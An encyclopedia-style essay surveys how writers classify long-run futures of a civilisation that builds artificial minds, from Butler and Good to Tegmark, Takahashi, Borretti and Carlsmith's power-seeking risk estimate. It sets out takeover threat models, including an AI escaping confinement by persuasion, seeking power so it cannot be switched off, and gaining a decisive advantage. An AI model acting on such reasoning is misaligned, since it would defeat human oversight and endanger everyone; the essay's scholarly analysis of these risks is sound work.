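# Long-run paths of a civilisation that can build artificial minds

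## Artificial minds and the long-run path of a civilisation

An artificial mind is a thinking system that runs on machines. A civilisation that can build such minds may lose control to them, hand its future to them, decline to build them, alter its own members until they can keep up, or find a way to coexist with them. Engineers, philosophers and novelists have written about these outcomes since the nineteenth century, mostly about humanity because it is the only technological civilisation anyone has observed.

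Bostrom (2009), in *The Future of Humanity*, argues that the long-run future can be studied if one sets aside the detail and asks only about fundamental features of the human condition, such as whether machine intelligence will surpass biological intelligence. He adds that predictions do not always become less accurate the further ahead they reach. We may know that a traveller will have arrived five hours after she sets out without knowing where she will be after one. The comparison holds only if something leads the different routes to the same end, and writers on artificial minds disagree about whether anything does.

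### Trajectories

Baum, Armstrong and colleagues (2019), in *Long-Term Trajectories of Human Civilization*, define a trajectory as the path human civilisation takes over the entire future period in which it could continue to exist. They sort trajectories into four classes: status quo, catastrophe, technological transformation and expansion into space. One can graph a trajectory by plotting an attribute, such as population or economic output, from the present onward. A branch point is a condition or event that decides which of several paths follows, such as the adoption of an effective worldwide ban on advanced AI.

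Baum and colleagues use such graphs to examine the effects of a delay. Suppose that after some breakthrough a civilisation grows as 2^t, doubling once in each unit of time, and that a breakthrough n units later would give 2^(t−n) instead. If growth continues until it reaches a fixed limit on size, such as what one planet can support, the delayed civilisation reaches the same limit and the delay has no lasting effect. If growth stops at a fixed date, the delayed civilisation stays smaller by a factor of 2^n, which is about a thousand for a delay of ten doublings.

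"Human" is the harder word in the definition. Baum and colleagues count a civilisation as human if it traces back to the present human population. This includes civilisations led by the genetic descendants of *Homo sapiens* and those led by beings, biological or not, that humans or their descendants engineered. They reasonably argue that over very long periods genetic drift would probably turn human descendants into another species anyway, so a definition tied to the species would end human civilisation at an arbitrary generation when nothing important happened.

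A drawback of this definition is that it gives one label to outcomes that most people would want to keep apart. If machines killed every human being and then ran a growing industrial economy for a million years, human civilisation would count as having continued, because humans engineered the machines. A graph of its output would climb the whole way, and it could look the same if humans had willingly handed over to the machines or copied their own minds into them. Baum and colleagues list AI that gets out of control and harms people among the causes of catastrophe. But among the ways in which technology could greatly raise the total value on Earth, they also mention, as a controversial possibility, that it might "outright replace humanity with something superior".

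On some of these paths, even the population is hard to count, because it is unclear whether a thousand running copies of one person's mind are one inhabitant or a thousand. Baum and colleagues ask for a qualitative account alongside the numbers, which largely addresses the problem. When artificial minds are involved, that account has to state who holds power, whether any humans are still alive, and whether they agreed to the change.

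### Basic terms

Designed AI means an artificial mind that is not a copy of any human brain. Claude, a language model from the American company Anthropic, is a present-day example, if it counts as a mind. An upload, or whole brain emulation, is a working copy of one human mind run on a computer. If engineers scanned a violinist's brain and the resulting program remembered her last concert, that program would be an upload. Baum and colleagues note that uploads might experience what feels like thousands of years in a few calendar years.

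A superintelligence is an intellect that greatly exceeds humans in virtually all domains of interest. A chess program that beats every grandmaster is not a superintelligence, because its advantage covers a single domain. A machine that outdid the best physicists at physics, the best generals at strategy and the best diplomats at negotiation would be much closer to being one. Enhancement raises the abilities of living human minds by biological or technical means. The stimulant drug modafinil is a modest example already in use.

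A singleton is a single decision-making power at the highest level, with no effective rival. It could be a world government, a dictator or a machine. Muehlhauser (2012), in a timeline of early ideas about AI risk, highlights Dennis Feltham Jones's 1966 novel *Colossus*, in which the United States and the Soviet Union race to build superintelligent computers and one of the computers improves itself enough to take control of the planet. The plot is also an example of takeover, in which AI systems seize decisive control against the will of humans. Singletons matter to the long run chiefly because nobody outside one is strong enough to reverse its decisions, which makes lock-in more likely. Lock-in is an event after which some feature of the distant future is far less uncertain than before.

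### Early history of the idea

Samuel Butler, an English writer then living in New Zealand, described two of the paths in a short letter, *Darwin Among the Machines*, published under the name Cellarius in The Press of Christchurch in June 1863. Butler observed that machines were developing far faster than animals or plants ever had, and that they were selected for their usefulness to humans rather than by natural selection. He concluded that humans were making their own successors, but he did not expect the successors to kill anyone. People would become to the machine "what the horse and the dog are to man", and would probably live better than before, because machines would still need humans to feed, repair and reproduce them.

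That comfort lasts only while machines need human help, and Butler allowed that they might one day reproduce without it. He ended his letter by calling for every machine of every sort to be destroyed, and added that if people found they could not do this, their servitude had already begun.

Butler later recorded that the letter was the first part he wrote of *Erewhon*, his 1872 novel, which imagines a country that had heeded the letter's call. Its people once had machinery well beyond that of Victorian England. Then a professor convinced them that machines would supplant the human race, and they destroyed every kind that had been in use for less than 271 years and outlawed further invention. This is an early picture of refusal, in which a civilisation that could build stronger artificial minds decides not to, or gives up those it has. It is hard to tell how earnestly Butler meant it. But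 the 271-year cutoff, which the Erewhonians reached after a series of compromises, is shrewd, because anyone who gives up dangerous machines has to decide which machines are dangerous.

A century later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed a mechanism by which machines could succeed humans. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, at every intellectual activity. Since designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design a better machine than humans can, the better machine could design one better still, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave human intelligence far behind. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, held that human survival depends on building an ultraintelligent machine early. In a passage that Vinge (1993) quotes in *The Coming Technological Singularity*,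 Good wrote that it would be the last invention humans need to make, provided it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

Good's argument gives stronger grounds for expecting machines to improve on themselves than for predicting how fast they would do so. His premises allow each improvement to be harder to find than the one before, in which case progress might be slow or level off. He also thought that someone would probably build the machine within the twentieth century, but no one did. His guess that the first one would contain vast artificial neural circuitry looks better, since artificial neural networks underlie today's leading AI systems.

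Unlike Good, who hoped for a docile machine, the roboticist Hans Moravec hoped that machines would be humanity's heirs. *Mind Children* (Moravec, 1988) presented intelligent machines as humanity's artificial progeny. Moravec expected a "postbiological or even supernatural" future rather than oblivion, in a line that Rasmus quoted when reviewing the book. This path is called succession when humans willingly hand the future to machine minds.

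In *After Life*, an article adapted from the book, Moravec (1989) also estimated when computers would match the human brain. He started from the retina, the best understood large part of the human nervous system. About a million fibres leave it, and each carries some ten results a second. Computer vision programs of the time needed at least 100 instructions to produce one such result, so the retina does the work of a billion instructions a second. The whole brain has about 1,000 times as many neurons as the retina and 100,000 times its volume. Moravec chose a compromise factor of 10,000, which gave 10 trillion instructions a second for the brain. Computing costs had been falling a thousandfold every twenty years, and at that rate a supercomputer would match the brain in a little over twenty years and a personal computer in forty.

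The calculation is simple, but its inputs are uncertain. At a 1992 workshop that Vinge describes, most participants accepted Moravec's estimate that computer hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. A minority suspected that single neurons compute far more than people generally believed, in which case the computers of the day might have fallen short by a factor of as much as ten billion. Moravec also knew that matching the brain's hardware would not supply the software, which he expected to come from robotics and to develop in stages, as animal minds had.

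Moravec thought a long life would lose much of its point if people spent it listening to machines explain their discoveries in baby talk. He considered genetic engineering too weak a remedy, because improved humans would still be made of protein and think with neurons that switch less than a thousand times a second. He proposed instead to move human minds into machines, which is the upload path.

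Vinge, a mathematician and science fiction writer, thought superhuman intelligence might arise in computers, in large networks together with their users, in people joined very closely to computers, or through biological improvement of the human brain. He said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030. He distinguished "weak superhumanity", a human-like mind running very fast, from a strong form that would differ in kind, and asked whether a dog's mind would reach any human insight after a thousand years of thinking at high speed. He thought even the weak form would be able to escape confinement, because a mind that thinks a million times faster than its guards would have years, by its own clock, to devise advice that would incidentally set it free.

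Vinge thought it unlikely that a civilisation could refuse to build artificial minds. He argued that every advance in automation brings such a large economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that someone else gets there first. He thought this would be true even if every government understood and feared the threat. He offered no study of actual bans to support this claim about the strength of competition.

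In a 2000 essay for Wired, Bill Joy, a cofounder of Sun Microsystems, called for relinquishment, meaning that we should limit the development of technologies that are too dangerous by limiting the pursuit of certain kinds of knowledge. He had robotics, genetic engineering and nanotechnology in mind. As a precedent, he cited the unilateral decision of the United States to abandon biological weapons, followed by the international conventions on biological weapons in 1972 and chemical weapons in 1993, in which states gave up a powerful technology because they judged themselves safer without it.

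Joy conceded that robotics differs greatly from those weapons, which governments developed largely in their own laboratories. Companies pursue robotics for profit, so inspectors would need access to commercial secrets on an unprecedented scale. In his Wired essay, he also doubted that uploading offered an escape, since he thought a person copied into a machine would probably no longer be human in any sense we understand. Kurzweil (2000), in *Promise and Peril*, replied within months that the technologies were inevitable and called for ethical guidelines and responsible oversight. Joy and his critics agreed on much of the danger but disagreed about whether people who foresee it can stop developing the technologies.

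### Where AI stands in late 2026

The end of Vinge's window is now four years off, and designed AI has moved quickly. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, measures the length of task that a model can complete half the time, based on how long the task takes a skilled human. *Time Horizon 1.1* (METR, January 2026) gave 3.5 minutes for GPT-4 (released March 2023) and 214 minutes for GPT-5 (released August 2025), though a correction in March 2026 lowered the values for recent models by up to a fifth. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of test environments that are all solvable by humans, the best model scored 0.50% at the launch in March 2026. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (ARC Prize Foundation, September 2026) reported 62.7% for GPT-6 Astra on the foundation's standard set-up. Most relevant to Good's argument, Anthropic stated in a September 2026 post on the pace of AI development that Claude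 "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development work, up from under 1% in February. That figure deserves some caution because people supervise the work and Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings. None of these results amounts to superintelligence, but they show AI systems taking on longer work, including some of the work of building their successors.

### What nobody has built

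Technologies for changing human minds have made no comparable advance. No one has run a working copy of a human brain on a computer, and no drug or implant makes a healthy adult vastly more intelligent. Vinge thought that amplifying human intelligence would very likely be an easier way to reach superhuman ability than building it from scratch. Progress on biological amplification has been slow so far, although people working with AI tools are an example of what he had in mind.

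Bostrom gives a reason to plan around machines and treatments that do not exist. His Technological Completion Conjecture is that if scientific and technological development does not effectively cease, humanity will obtain every important basic capability that some possible technology could provide. He explains that the conjecture could fail if some capability stayed out of reach however long people worked at it, or if people never developed a technology that they could have developed. A lasting refusal to develop a technology would be a failure of the second kind. Bostrom also points out that obtaining a capability does not determine whether or how anyone will use it.

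By his account, the outcome may depend on which technologies arrive first. If uploading or strong enhancement had come first, much-improved human minds could have designed the first superintelligent machines. Designed AI is currently well ahead, and Baum and colleagues expect that it could speed up biotechnology and nanotechnology. People who hope to enhance or upload themselves may then need help from machines that are already more capable than they are.

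## How the possible paths are classified

Published schemes sort futures by different criteria, so two writers can agree on every fact about a future and still classify it differently. For example, a future in which machines run every government and humans live comfortably under them would look like a disaster in a scheme based on who holds power, but a success in one based on living standards.

### Level of development

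Bostrom classifies the paths by one variable, the level of technological development, which he plots against time. A band in the middle of his graph represents the human condition, and each of his four families of paths is a different pattern in the curve. In extinction, the curve drops to zero. In recurrent collapse, it rises and falls within the band as civilisation repeatedly collapses and rebuilds. In a plateau, it levels off within the band, either close to the present level or somewhat higher. In posthumanity, it rises above the band.

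Bostrom sets the top of the band at the point where a condition becomes posthuman, meaning that it has at least one of several features, such as a population above a trillion, a life expectancy above 500 years, or a large fraction of people whose cognitive capacities lie more than two standard deviations above the current human maximum. He admits that this definition is vague and arbitrary. A trillion people with ordinary brains would qualify, so "posthuman" can describe changed circumstances as well as changed people.

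This classification is too coarse for anyone interested in artificial minds. Worlds of uploads, worlds of greatly enhanced humans and worlds that superintelligent machines run for our benefit would all count as posthumanity. A machine takeover is hard to classify because Bostrom says a species can end either by turning into something new, which he treats under posthumanity, or by dying out with no meaningful replacement. The label would depend on whether the machines counted as a replacement.

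Bostrom's plateau has a similar problem. He points out that a plateau by choice would require a global and permanent refusal, and that the means of enforcing it, such as worldwide surveillance or mind control, might change human life enough to count as posthuman. A society that banned advanced AI to stay human could therefore become posthuman by enforcing the ban.

Baum and colleagues describe four classes of future, in which civilisation stays roughly level (status quo), shrinks (catastrophe), or may expand through a technological breakthrough (technological transformation) or by settling space (astronomical). Each class is defined by a different criterion, not by its place on a single scale. Status quo futures are defined by their resemblance to the present, catastrophes by the harm done, technological transformations by their cause, and astronomical futures by where people or machines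 live. The classes can therefore overlap, so if an AI killed all humans and then settled the galaxy, its trajectory would be a catastrophe, a technological transformation and an astronomical future.

Baum and colleagues acknowledge that some scenarios fit several classes, and they think scenarios that fit none are unlikely. They keep the classes separate partly because each draws on its own scholarship, such as demography and economics for the status quo and astrobiology for expansion into space. That is a good reason when founding a field of study, but it is less helpful for working out which path a civilisation is on. Even the status quo is hard to define, since it could mean that the state of the world continues, that its trends continue, or that the trends in its trends do. Baum and colleagues define it as a future with no radical change in the state of civilisation or its underlying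 trends. United Nations projections for 2100 ranging from roughly 9.5 to 13.5 billion people all fit this definition.

### Humans and superintelligence

The physicist Max Tegmark sorts the possible paths by whether and how humans and superintelligence end up living together. *AI Aftermath Scenarios* (Conn, 2017) condenses the twelve scenarios in Tegmark's book *Life 3.0* to a sentence or two each. Innovation Vista's summary of the book groups them into scenarios where superintelligence coexists with humans, where something prevents superintelligence, and where humanity dies out.

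Five scenarios involve coexistence. In Libertarian Utopia, humans, cyborgs, uploads and superintelligences live in peace because of property rights. A Benevolent Dictator is an AI that openly runs society by strict rules, and most people approve. A Protector God is nearly all-powerful but hides so well that many humans doubt it exists. An Enslaved God is confined by humans and produces technology and wealth that they can use for good or ill. A Zookeeper is an AI that keeps some humans, who lament their fate.

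In four more paths, something prevents superintelligence. In Gatekeeper, a superintelligent AI has the goal of stopping anyone from creating another while interfering as little as possible. In the path called 1984, a human surveillance state bans certain kinds of AI research. In Reversion, people return to pre-technological life in the style of the Amish. In Egalitarian Utopia, humans, cyborgs and uploads share a world with no property and a guaranteed income, and nobody has much incentive to build a superintelligence.

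Humanity ends in the remaining three paths. In Conquerors, AIs get rid of humans by a method humans do not understand. In Descendants, AIs replace humans but give them a graceful exit, and people come to regard the AIs with something like a parent's pride. In Self-destruction, humans drive themselves extinct, through means such as nuclear war or engineered disease, before anyone creates a superintelligence.

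The twelve scenarios are vivid but roughly grouped. Innovation Vista's summary lists the Zookeeper among the friendly AIs that want to coexist, although it keeps people in a zoo. Gatekeeper appears under prevention, although the scenario starts with someone building a superintelligence. None of the twelve describes a world that keeps trying to build superintelligence and keeps failing.

### Constraints and branch points

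That gap is one of the four outcomes in a scheme by Koichi Takahashi, a researcher at the Japanese institute RIKEN. He mostly leaves human welfare aside and asks what could hold machines back. *Scenarios and branch points to future machine intelligence* (Takahashi, 2023) is a translation of a paper he first presented in Japanese in 2018. In his upper-bound scenario, machines never learn to operate without instructions from humans. In the ecosystem scenario, they learn to do so, but limits on their performance leave many interdependent agents, none of them dominant. Humans cannot shut the network down because they depend on it, as they already depend on the internet and power grids.

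In the singleton scenario, one agent improves itself until it has a decisive strategic advantage, which Takahashi defines as having effective countermeasures against every possible move by its opponents. In the multipolar scenario, such an advantage is technically possible, but treaties, politics or rivalry among the agents keep anyone from getting it.

Six constraints determine which of these outcomes occurs. Takahashi's autonomy constraint is whether a machine can cope with a wide range of situations, including exceptional ones. Such a machine is physically possible if a system that computes exactly what a brain computes would also think as well as a brain, but nobody knows what resources it would take to design one. The self-improvement constraint is whether an agent can design something better than itself without using more computing power. This would be much easier if minds were modular,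 because the agent could improve one part at a time and each search would be far smaller. Takahashi notes that no one had tested whether a human-level mind can be modular.

Under thermodynamics, erasing one bit of information takes at least k_B T ln 2 of energy, where k_B is Boltzmann's constant and T the temperature. At room temperature this is about 2.87 × 10⁻²¹ joules. Takahashi estimates that the human brain does about 10¹⁶ calculations a second on 10 watts, or 10⁻¹⁵ joules per calculation. He puts the physical minimum for one arithmetic operation at roughly 10⁻¹⁸ joules, a thousand times less, though his formula gives 10⁻¹⁹ or below for ten-bit numbers. It is therefore physically possible for a machine to match the brain's performance on the same power. But conventional computers that went far beyond human performance would need a great deal of energy. Reversible computers, which do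 not erase information, would avoid this limit, though it is uncertain when anyone will have useful ones.

An agent that wants more ability from the same resources eventually needs new hardware, which is subject to the constraint on physical infrastructure. New hardware may depend on physical effects that no one has used before, so the agent has to run experiments, and an experiment takes as long as the process it studies. Simulation does not always help, because simulating matter in fine detail usually takes longer than observing it.

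Under the constraint on relative advantage, an agent must predict what its rivals will do in order to dominate them, and the computation this takes often grows exponentially with the number of variables. If each extra variable doubles the computation, a thousand times more computing power lets the agent handle only about ten more variables. Takahashi concludes that an agent needs an overwhelming lead to be certain of dominating its rivals. But he says an agent that gains a large temporary lead by chance might make it permanent before the others catch up.

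The last constraint, locality, comes from the speed of light. A signal needs about a fifteenth of a second to travel halfway round the Earth, so a mind spread over the planet would react more slowly than a compact rival. It could instead station copies of itself everywhere, but they would either lose time waiting for one another or risk disagreeing.

Takahashi describes two ways an agent could gain a decisive advantage. It could expand outward until it controls most of the world's computing resources, or it could turn inward and keep renewing its own hardware until its lead grows exponentially.

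| Constraint that holds | What it blocks |
|---|---|
| Autonomy | Singleton, multipolar and ecosystem, unless a machine can improve itself past the obstacle |
| Self-improvement | Singleton and multipolar |
| Thermodynamic efficiency | The inward route to a singleton, for conventional computers |
| Physical infrastructure | The inward route to a singleton |
| Relative advantage | The outward route to a singleton, barring a lucky lead |
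| Locality | The outward route to a singleton, and a superintelligence that "awakens" in a computer network |

If constraints block both routes, the ecosystem scenario remains. These constraints also rule out the multipolar scenario, because Takahashi defines it as a world in which a singleton is technically possible. The relative-advantage constraint is a partial exception. He counts interaction among the agents as one of the things that can keep a world multipolar, so a world kept in balance only by this constraint could be classified as either multipolar or an ecosystem.

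No physical constraint separates the singleton from the multipolar scenario. Takahashi suggests the split may depend on whether designers can limit an agent's tendency to acquire resources. He concedes that one could treat the multipolar scenario as an ecosystem of superintelligences, in which case his four outcomes overlap. Enhanced humans and people joined to machines also count as part of the ecosystem, unless they start renewing their own physical parts.

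Takahashi assumes that someone will develop any technology that physics permits and that promises an economic or other benefit. Vinge argued for something close to this, but Takahashi takes it as a premise. It leaves almost no room for a civilisation to refuse such a technology permanently. He includes treaties only as a means of slowing development, and one that may fail.

*Possible Futures*, a blog post from November (Borretti, 2026), gives human choices a larger role. It sets out a tree of questions with ten endings, two of which branch off before the main questions. In Misuse Doom, an AI ends the world by following its operator's orders, or only speeds up research at a legitimate laboratory that accidentally starts a pandemic. Butlerian Jihad, named after the crusade against thinking machines in Frank Herbert's *Dune*, covers anything from a similar revolt to an international agreement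 against superintelligent AI.

The next split in the tree is whether AI becomes massively better than humans at almost all cognitive tasks. If it does not, weaker AI may still automate almost all jobs. The result is then a Permanent Underclass, in which people live on capital or welfare and those without capital have no way to rise. If most people stay in work instead, the result is Enduring Complementarity.

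If superintelligence arrives, Borretti divides the paths by whether people have managed to instil their values in it. If they haven't, it either destroys humanity (Classic Doom) or leaves humans more or less alone and goes to another star (Orion's Arm, named after a science fiction setting). If they have, the superintelligence may follow an impersonal system of values, in which case it prevents rivals from emerging and becomes the Singleton. Or it may follow its operator's intent, in which case the outcome depends on how many such AIs there are. One gives a World State under its operator, a few give Power Concentration, and many give MAD World.

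Borretti's distinction between values and intent is useful because Takahashi's singleton could either act on its own principles or obey one person. But the tree distinguishes one superintelligence from many only when they obey their operators, although disobedient ones could also be numerous. The Singleton ending covers both a "night watchman" that only prevents dangerous rivals and an AI whose values lead it to pulp humanity and fill the universe with insects. The tree omits enhanced humans and uploads. It does let a failed ban lead back to the start, which suits refusal better than making every choice final.

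### Three questions

Each scheme leaves out something that another includes, and most of the gaps close if one describes any future by answering three separate questions:

- Which minds are the most capable: unmodified humans, enhanced humans, uploads or designed AI?
- Who makes the decisions that bind everyone: humans or their descendants, humans and machines jointly, machines, or no one?
- Is the building of stronger minds open, limited or stopped?

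The answers give 4 × 4 × 3 = 48 combinations, forming the kind of grid used in morphological analysis, a method familiar to futures researchers. The grid works only with some conventions. "Most capable" means most capable across the whole range of intellectual work. A person with implants counts as an enhanced human as long as a living brain does an essential part of the thinking.

A decision binds everyone if no person, state or machine can escape it. By this test, no one makes decisions for everyone in 2026, because sovereign states still act independently on most matters, however firmly each rules at home. Humans and machines decide jointly if they share decisions or if each settles some matters that the other cannot overrule. Uploads count as human descendants, and designed AIs count as machines. This differs from Baum and colleagues, who still class a civilisation led by engineered robots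 as human. Readers who share Joy's doubt that an uploaded person is still human can count uploads as machines and keep the rest of the classification.

A stronger mind is one that would match or surpass the most capable minds of its day. Building stronger minds is open if anyone with the means may try, even if nobody succeeds. It is limited if only certain builders or designs are allowed, and stopped if no one tries, whether because of law, force, poverty or lack of interest. Under these definitions, the present world is "unmodified humans, no one, open".

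The next table classifies Tegmark's scenarios. "Probably" marks an answer that his descriptions, at least in summary, leave open. Where an AI or its owners stay in control of living humans, they are assumed to restrain potential rivals, as the Benevolent Dictator explicitly does.

| Scenario | Most capable minds | Who binds everyone | Building stronger minds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Libertarian Utopia | Designed AI | Probably no one | Probably open |
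| Benevolent Dictator | Designed AI | Machines | Limited |
| Protector God | Designed AI | Machines | Probably limited |
| Enslaved God | Designed AI | Humans | Probably limited |
| Zookeeper | Designed AI | Machines | Probably limited |
| Gatekeeper | Designed AI | Humans and machines jointly | Stopped |
| 1984 | Unmodified humans | Humans | Stopped |
| Reversion | Unmodified humans | Probably no one | Stopped |
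| Egalitarian Utopia | Uploads or enhanced humans | Probably humans or their descendants | Stopped, for lack of incentive |
| Conquerors | Designed AI | Machines | Probably open |
| Descendants | Designed AI | Machines | Probably open |
| Self-destruction | No answer | No answer | No answer |

Some of these paths look fragile. In Reversion, nobody builds stronger minds, but a world of scattered farming communities probably has no authority that could stop one of them from starting again. Egalitarian Utopia depends on nobody wanting a superintelligence badly enough to make one. Enslaved God combines the most capable minds with human rule, which lasts only while those minds stay confined.

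### Gatekeeper and Self-destruction

The Gatekeeper scenario is hard to classify because an AI stops further AI. It shares the label "stopped" with the 1984 scenario and "designed AI" with the Benevolent Dictator scenario, but grouping it with either would be misleading.

The hard part of classifying the Gatekeeper case is deciding who rules. "Jointly" is the better answer, though it suggests more cooperation than there may be. Humans make all the laws except on the one matter the Gatekeeper controls, where nobody can overrule it. One could answer "machines", because that matter may shape everything that comes later, but this would hide the difference between a machine that governs people and one that restricts them on a single matter.

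A human ban needs people in each generation to uphold it, whereas a Gatekeeper, an AI that stops anyone from building another superintelligence, could go on enforcing its rule after everyone had forgotten the reason. A Gatekeeper counts as refusal if a civilisation builds it because it wants no more superintelligences. If an AI adopts the role by itself and overrides people who object, that is a takeover, even if daily life hardly changes.

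The classifying questions have no answers after self-destruction, because no minds are left, so it needs a forty-ninth class. This class should cover every ending in which no mind remains that could carry on a civilisation, whatever the cause. Tegmark's scenario involves causes other than AI, but Borretti's Misuse Doom also belongs here if the AI involved cannot keep itself running afterwards. Baum and colleagues observe that economic production might continue after human extinction if it were automated enough, but a world whose factories kept running without any mind to direct them would still belong to this class.

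Conquerors is outside the class because machine minds survive. A collapse with survivors is also outside it. The survivors would be unmodified humans, under no common authority, who had stopped building minds because they could no longer make computers. The answers are the same three as for Reversion. The survivors would differ from people who chose that life mainly in how they came to it, and perhaps in how eagerly they would rebuild.

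### Overlap, gaps and routes

A good classification has classes that do not overlap and together cover every case. It should also separate end states from the routes that lead to them.

The three questions produce little overlap, because a future can have only one answer to each question at a time if the conventions hold. Ties are still possible, since uploads and designed AI might be equally capable, or a person's thinking might be split so evenly between brain and machine that no one could say which part was essential. In those cases the entry should give both answers, as the table does for Egalitarian Utopia.

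The grid also covers cases missing from Tegmark's list. A world that keeps trying and failing to build superintelligence falls under unmodified humans, with building open. A world of several rival superintelligences with no common ruler falls under designed AI, with no one ruling and building open. Other cases are harder to classify. A network that woke up together with its users, one of Vinge's possibilities, would be partly designed and partly made of people. In Orion's Arm, humans and superintelligences live in different volumes of space, so it makes sense to classify each region separately.

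The grid separates ability from authority, so it can classify futures in which the most capable mind does not rule. In *Plan B for Strong AI*, the historian Bess (2020) imagines an android called Tóngzhì that redesigns itself, with its creators' help, until it outgrows its body and spreads through the material world as a cloud of intelligence. It has a neutral effect on human civilisation and seems inclined to leave the rest of the planet in peace. Tóngzhì would be the most capable mind on Earth, yet humans might go on governing themselves much as before.

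Confusing end states with the routes to them is harder to avoid. Tegmark's Conquerors scenario is an event, while his Zookeeper scenario is a condition that people live in. Borretti calls both Misuse Doom and the Butlerian Jihad futures, but the first is a way of dying and the second is a decision that may be reversed.

The three answers describe a civilisation at one date, so a trajectory is a series of such answers. In an invented example, the answers in 2026 are "unmodified humans, no one, open". In 2040 a world body with real power starts to license AI projects, and the answers become "unmodified humans, humans, limited". The body breaks up in 2070 and companies build superintelligences, so the answers change to "designed AI, no one, open". By 2090 one system has overpowered its rivals and governs everyone, and the answers are "designed AI, machines, limited". Each change marks a branch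 point. An entry in the grid need not last, and Bostrom argues that levels of development between extinction and posthumanity would seldom last.

The 2090 entry would have been the same if people had voted to put the machine in charge. Conquerors and Descendants have identical answers in the table, although machines massacre humans in the first and humans willingly let machines succeed them in the second. The table also does not distinguish the Benevolent Dictator from the Zookeeper. Every entry therefore still needs a note on whether the humans involved survived, what condition they were in, and whether they consented.

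## AI systems that seize control

In a takeover, unlike a willing handover, humans do not agree to give up control. How likely a takeover is depends on a chain of claims, and people who disagree about the likelihood usually accept some of the claims and reject others.

### The takeover argument

The argument has four steps. People build capable AI systems that pursue goals. The goals turn out to differ from ours. Power is useful for almost any goal, so the systems try to gain it. Humans try to stop them and fail.

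*Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (Carlsmith, 2021) applies this argument to systems with three properties. They outperform the best humans at some tasks that bring power in today's world, such as scientific research, military strategy or persuasion. They make and carry out plans in pursuit of objectives. They also model the world well enough to predict what gaining power over people would achieve. A system could have all three properties without being superintelligent.

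An AI could have reason to seek power without being malicious. An AI whose goal was to cure a disease would do better with more money, more computers and nobody able to switch it off, and so would an AI whose goal was to win at chess. Carlsmith contrasts this with contamination from a nuclear accident, which is hard to clean up but isn't trying to spread, whereas an AI that wanted power would work against the people containing it. The incentive is weaker for some systems, such as a program that translates one page and then stops, because they would gain little from more resources.

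Some writers support the argument by comparing humans to chimpanzees, whose fate now depends on a more intelligent species. Carlsmith finds this suggestive but far from conclusive. Chimpanzees did nothing to steer human evolution, while humans control many aspects of how they build AI.

### Carlsmith's calculation

Carlsmith, then a researcher at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, estimated how likely the whole chain was to come true by 2070. He split it into six premises and gave each a probability, assuming the earlier ones were true.

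| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build such systems | 65% | 65% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 52% |
| It is much harder to build systems that would not seek power in unintended ways than systems that would, but still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 21% |
| Some deployed systems seek power in ways that do great damage, say over $1 trillion | 65% | 14% |
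| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 5.4% |
| The disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

An existential catastrophe is, roughly, an event that drastically reduces the value of a civilisation's possible futures. The product of the six probabilities is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

Each number reflects a particular doubt. Carlsmith was not certain of the second premise because collections of specialised programs might do most of the work that people want from AI, with no single system that plans and understands power. He doubted the fourth because he expected smaller failures to alert people before a very large one. He doubted the fifth because a trillion dollars of damage, about the cost of six Hurricane Katrinas, is far less than the defeat of the human race.

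In May 2022 Carlsmith raised his estimate to more than 10%. The faster arrival of capable AI cannot explain all of that increase, because even if the first premise were certain, the original product would rise only to about 8%. A total above 10% also requires higher probabilities for some of the later premises, or more weight on routes to catastrophe that the six premises leave out. Carlsmith put little trust in the exact number. When he tried low and high values for the premises, the result ranged from about 1% to about 40%.

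### How multiplying can mislead

The probability that two claims are both true equals the probability of the first times the probability of the second given the first. The calculation relies on this rule, but the numbers to put into it are hard to choose.

In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, Nate Soares argues that estimating a risk by multiplying the probabilities of several steps lowers the estimate. Soares works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which has long warned about superintelligence. He observes that a person who wants to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability of around a half. Six such steps multiply to 1 in 64 and three to 1 in 8, whatever the subject. He calls this the multi-stage fallacy.

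People also find it hard to imagine that the earlier steps have already come true. If two premises each have a 50% chance of being true and are unrelated, both will be true 25% of the time. If one underlying cause, such as incompetent government, determines both, the figure is 50%. Soares suspects that causes of this kind link Carlsmith's premises. He got 77% from a three-premise version of the argument, in which he gave the premises 85%, 95% and 95%. With all six premises he got about 69%, though nothing about the world had changed.

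The product of the premises' probabilities also excludes catastrophes that happen when one of the premises is false. For example, someone might build a dangerous system out of scientific curiosity even though the incentives are weak. Carlsmith therefore treats his figure as a lower bound, but he thinks such cases add only a percentage point or two.

Multiplying probabilities can also overstate the danger. Soares gives an example, with numbers he does not endorse, in which humanity survives only if it has at least 20 years to prepare, the technical problem is fairly easy, and researchers work on it seriously and competently. Probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60% give a 22.5% chance of survival, and so a 77.5% chance of catastrophe. Carlsmith replied that people might survive even if not all three conditions hold, a possibility the calculation leaves out.

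People can also overstate the risk by overlooking that one step can make the next less likely. A trillion-dollar disaster might frighten governments into banning the systems responsible, which would lower the probability of the fifth premise, that the disaster grows into a takeover.

Carlsmith defends multiplying probabilities on the grounds that some arguments need several things to be true. If someone predicts that lightning will strike you while a shark is eating you, shortly after you win the lottery, it makes sense to multiply the probabilities. He thinks the AI argument has at least three separate parts: the technology arrives, the technical problem is hard, and people fail to solve it. That is fair, but it doesn't settle how closely the parts are related, which accounts for much of the gap between 5% and 77%.

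### The strong form of the case

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares warn in the title of their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that building superintelligence would kill everyone. In *The Problem* (2024), MIRI says it expects human extinction if researchers build superintelligence with anything like the field's current understanding or methods. MIRI also thinks a sufficiently aggressive policy response could prevent this.

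MIRI argues that AI will not stop at the human level. Within a year, programs that play the board game Go went from never beating the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Transistors switch at least ten million times faster than neurons fire, and engineers can add processors to a computer more easily than evolution could enlarge the human skull. MIRI then argues that a superintelligence would very likely pursue goals, that those goals would very likely be the wrong ones, and that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be lethal.

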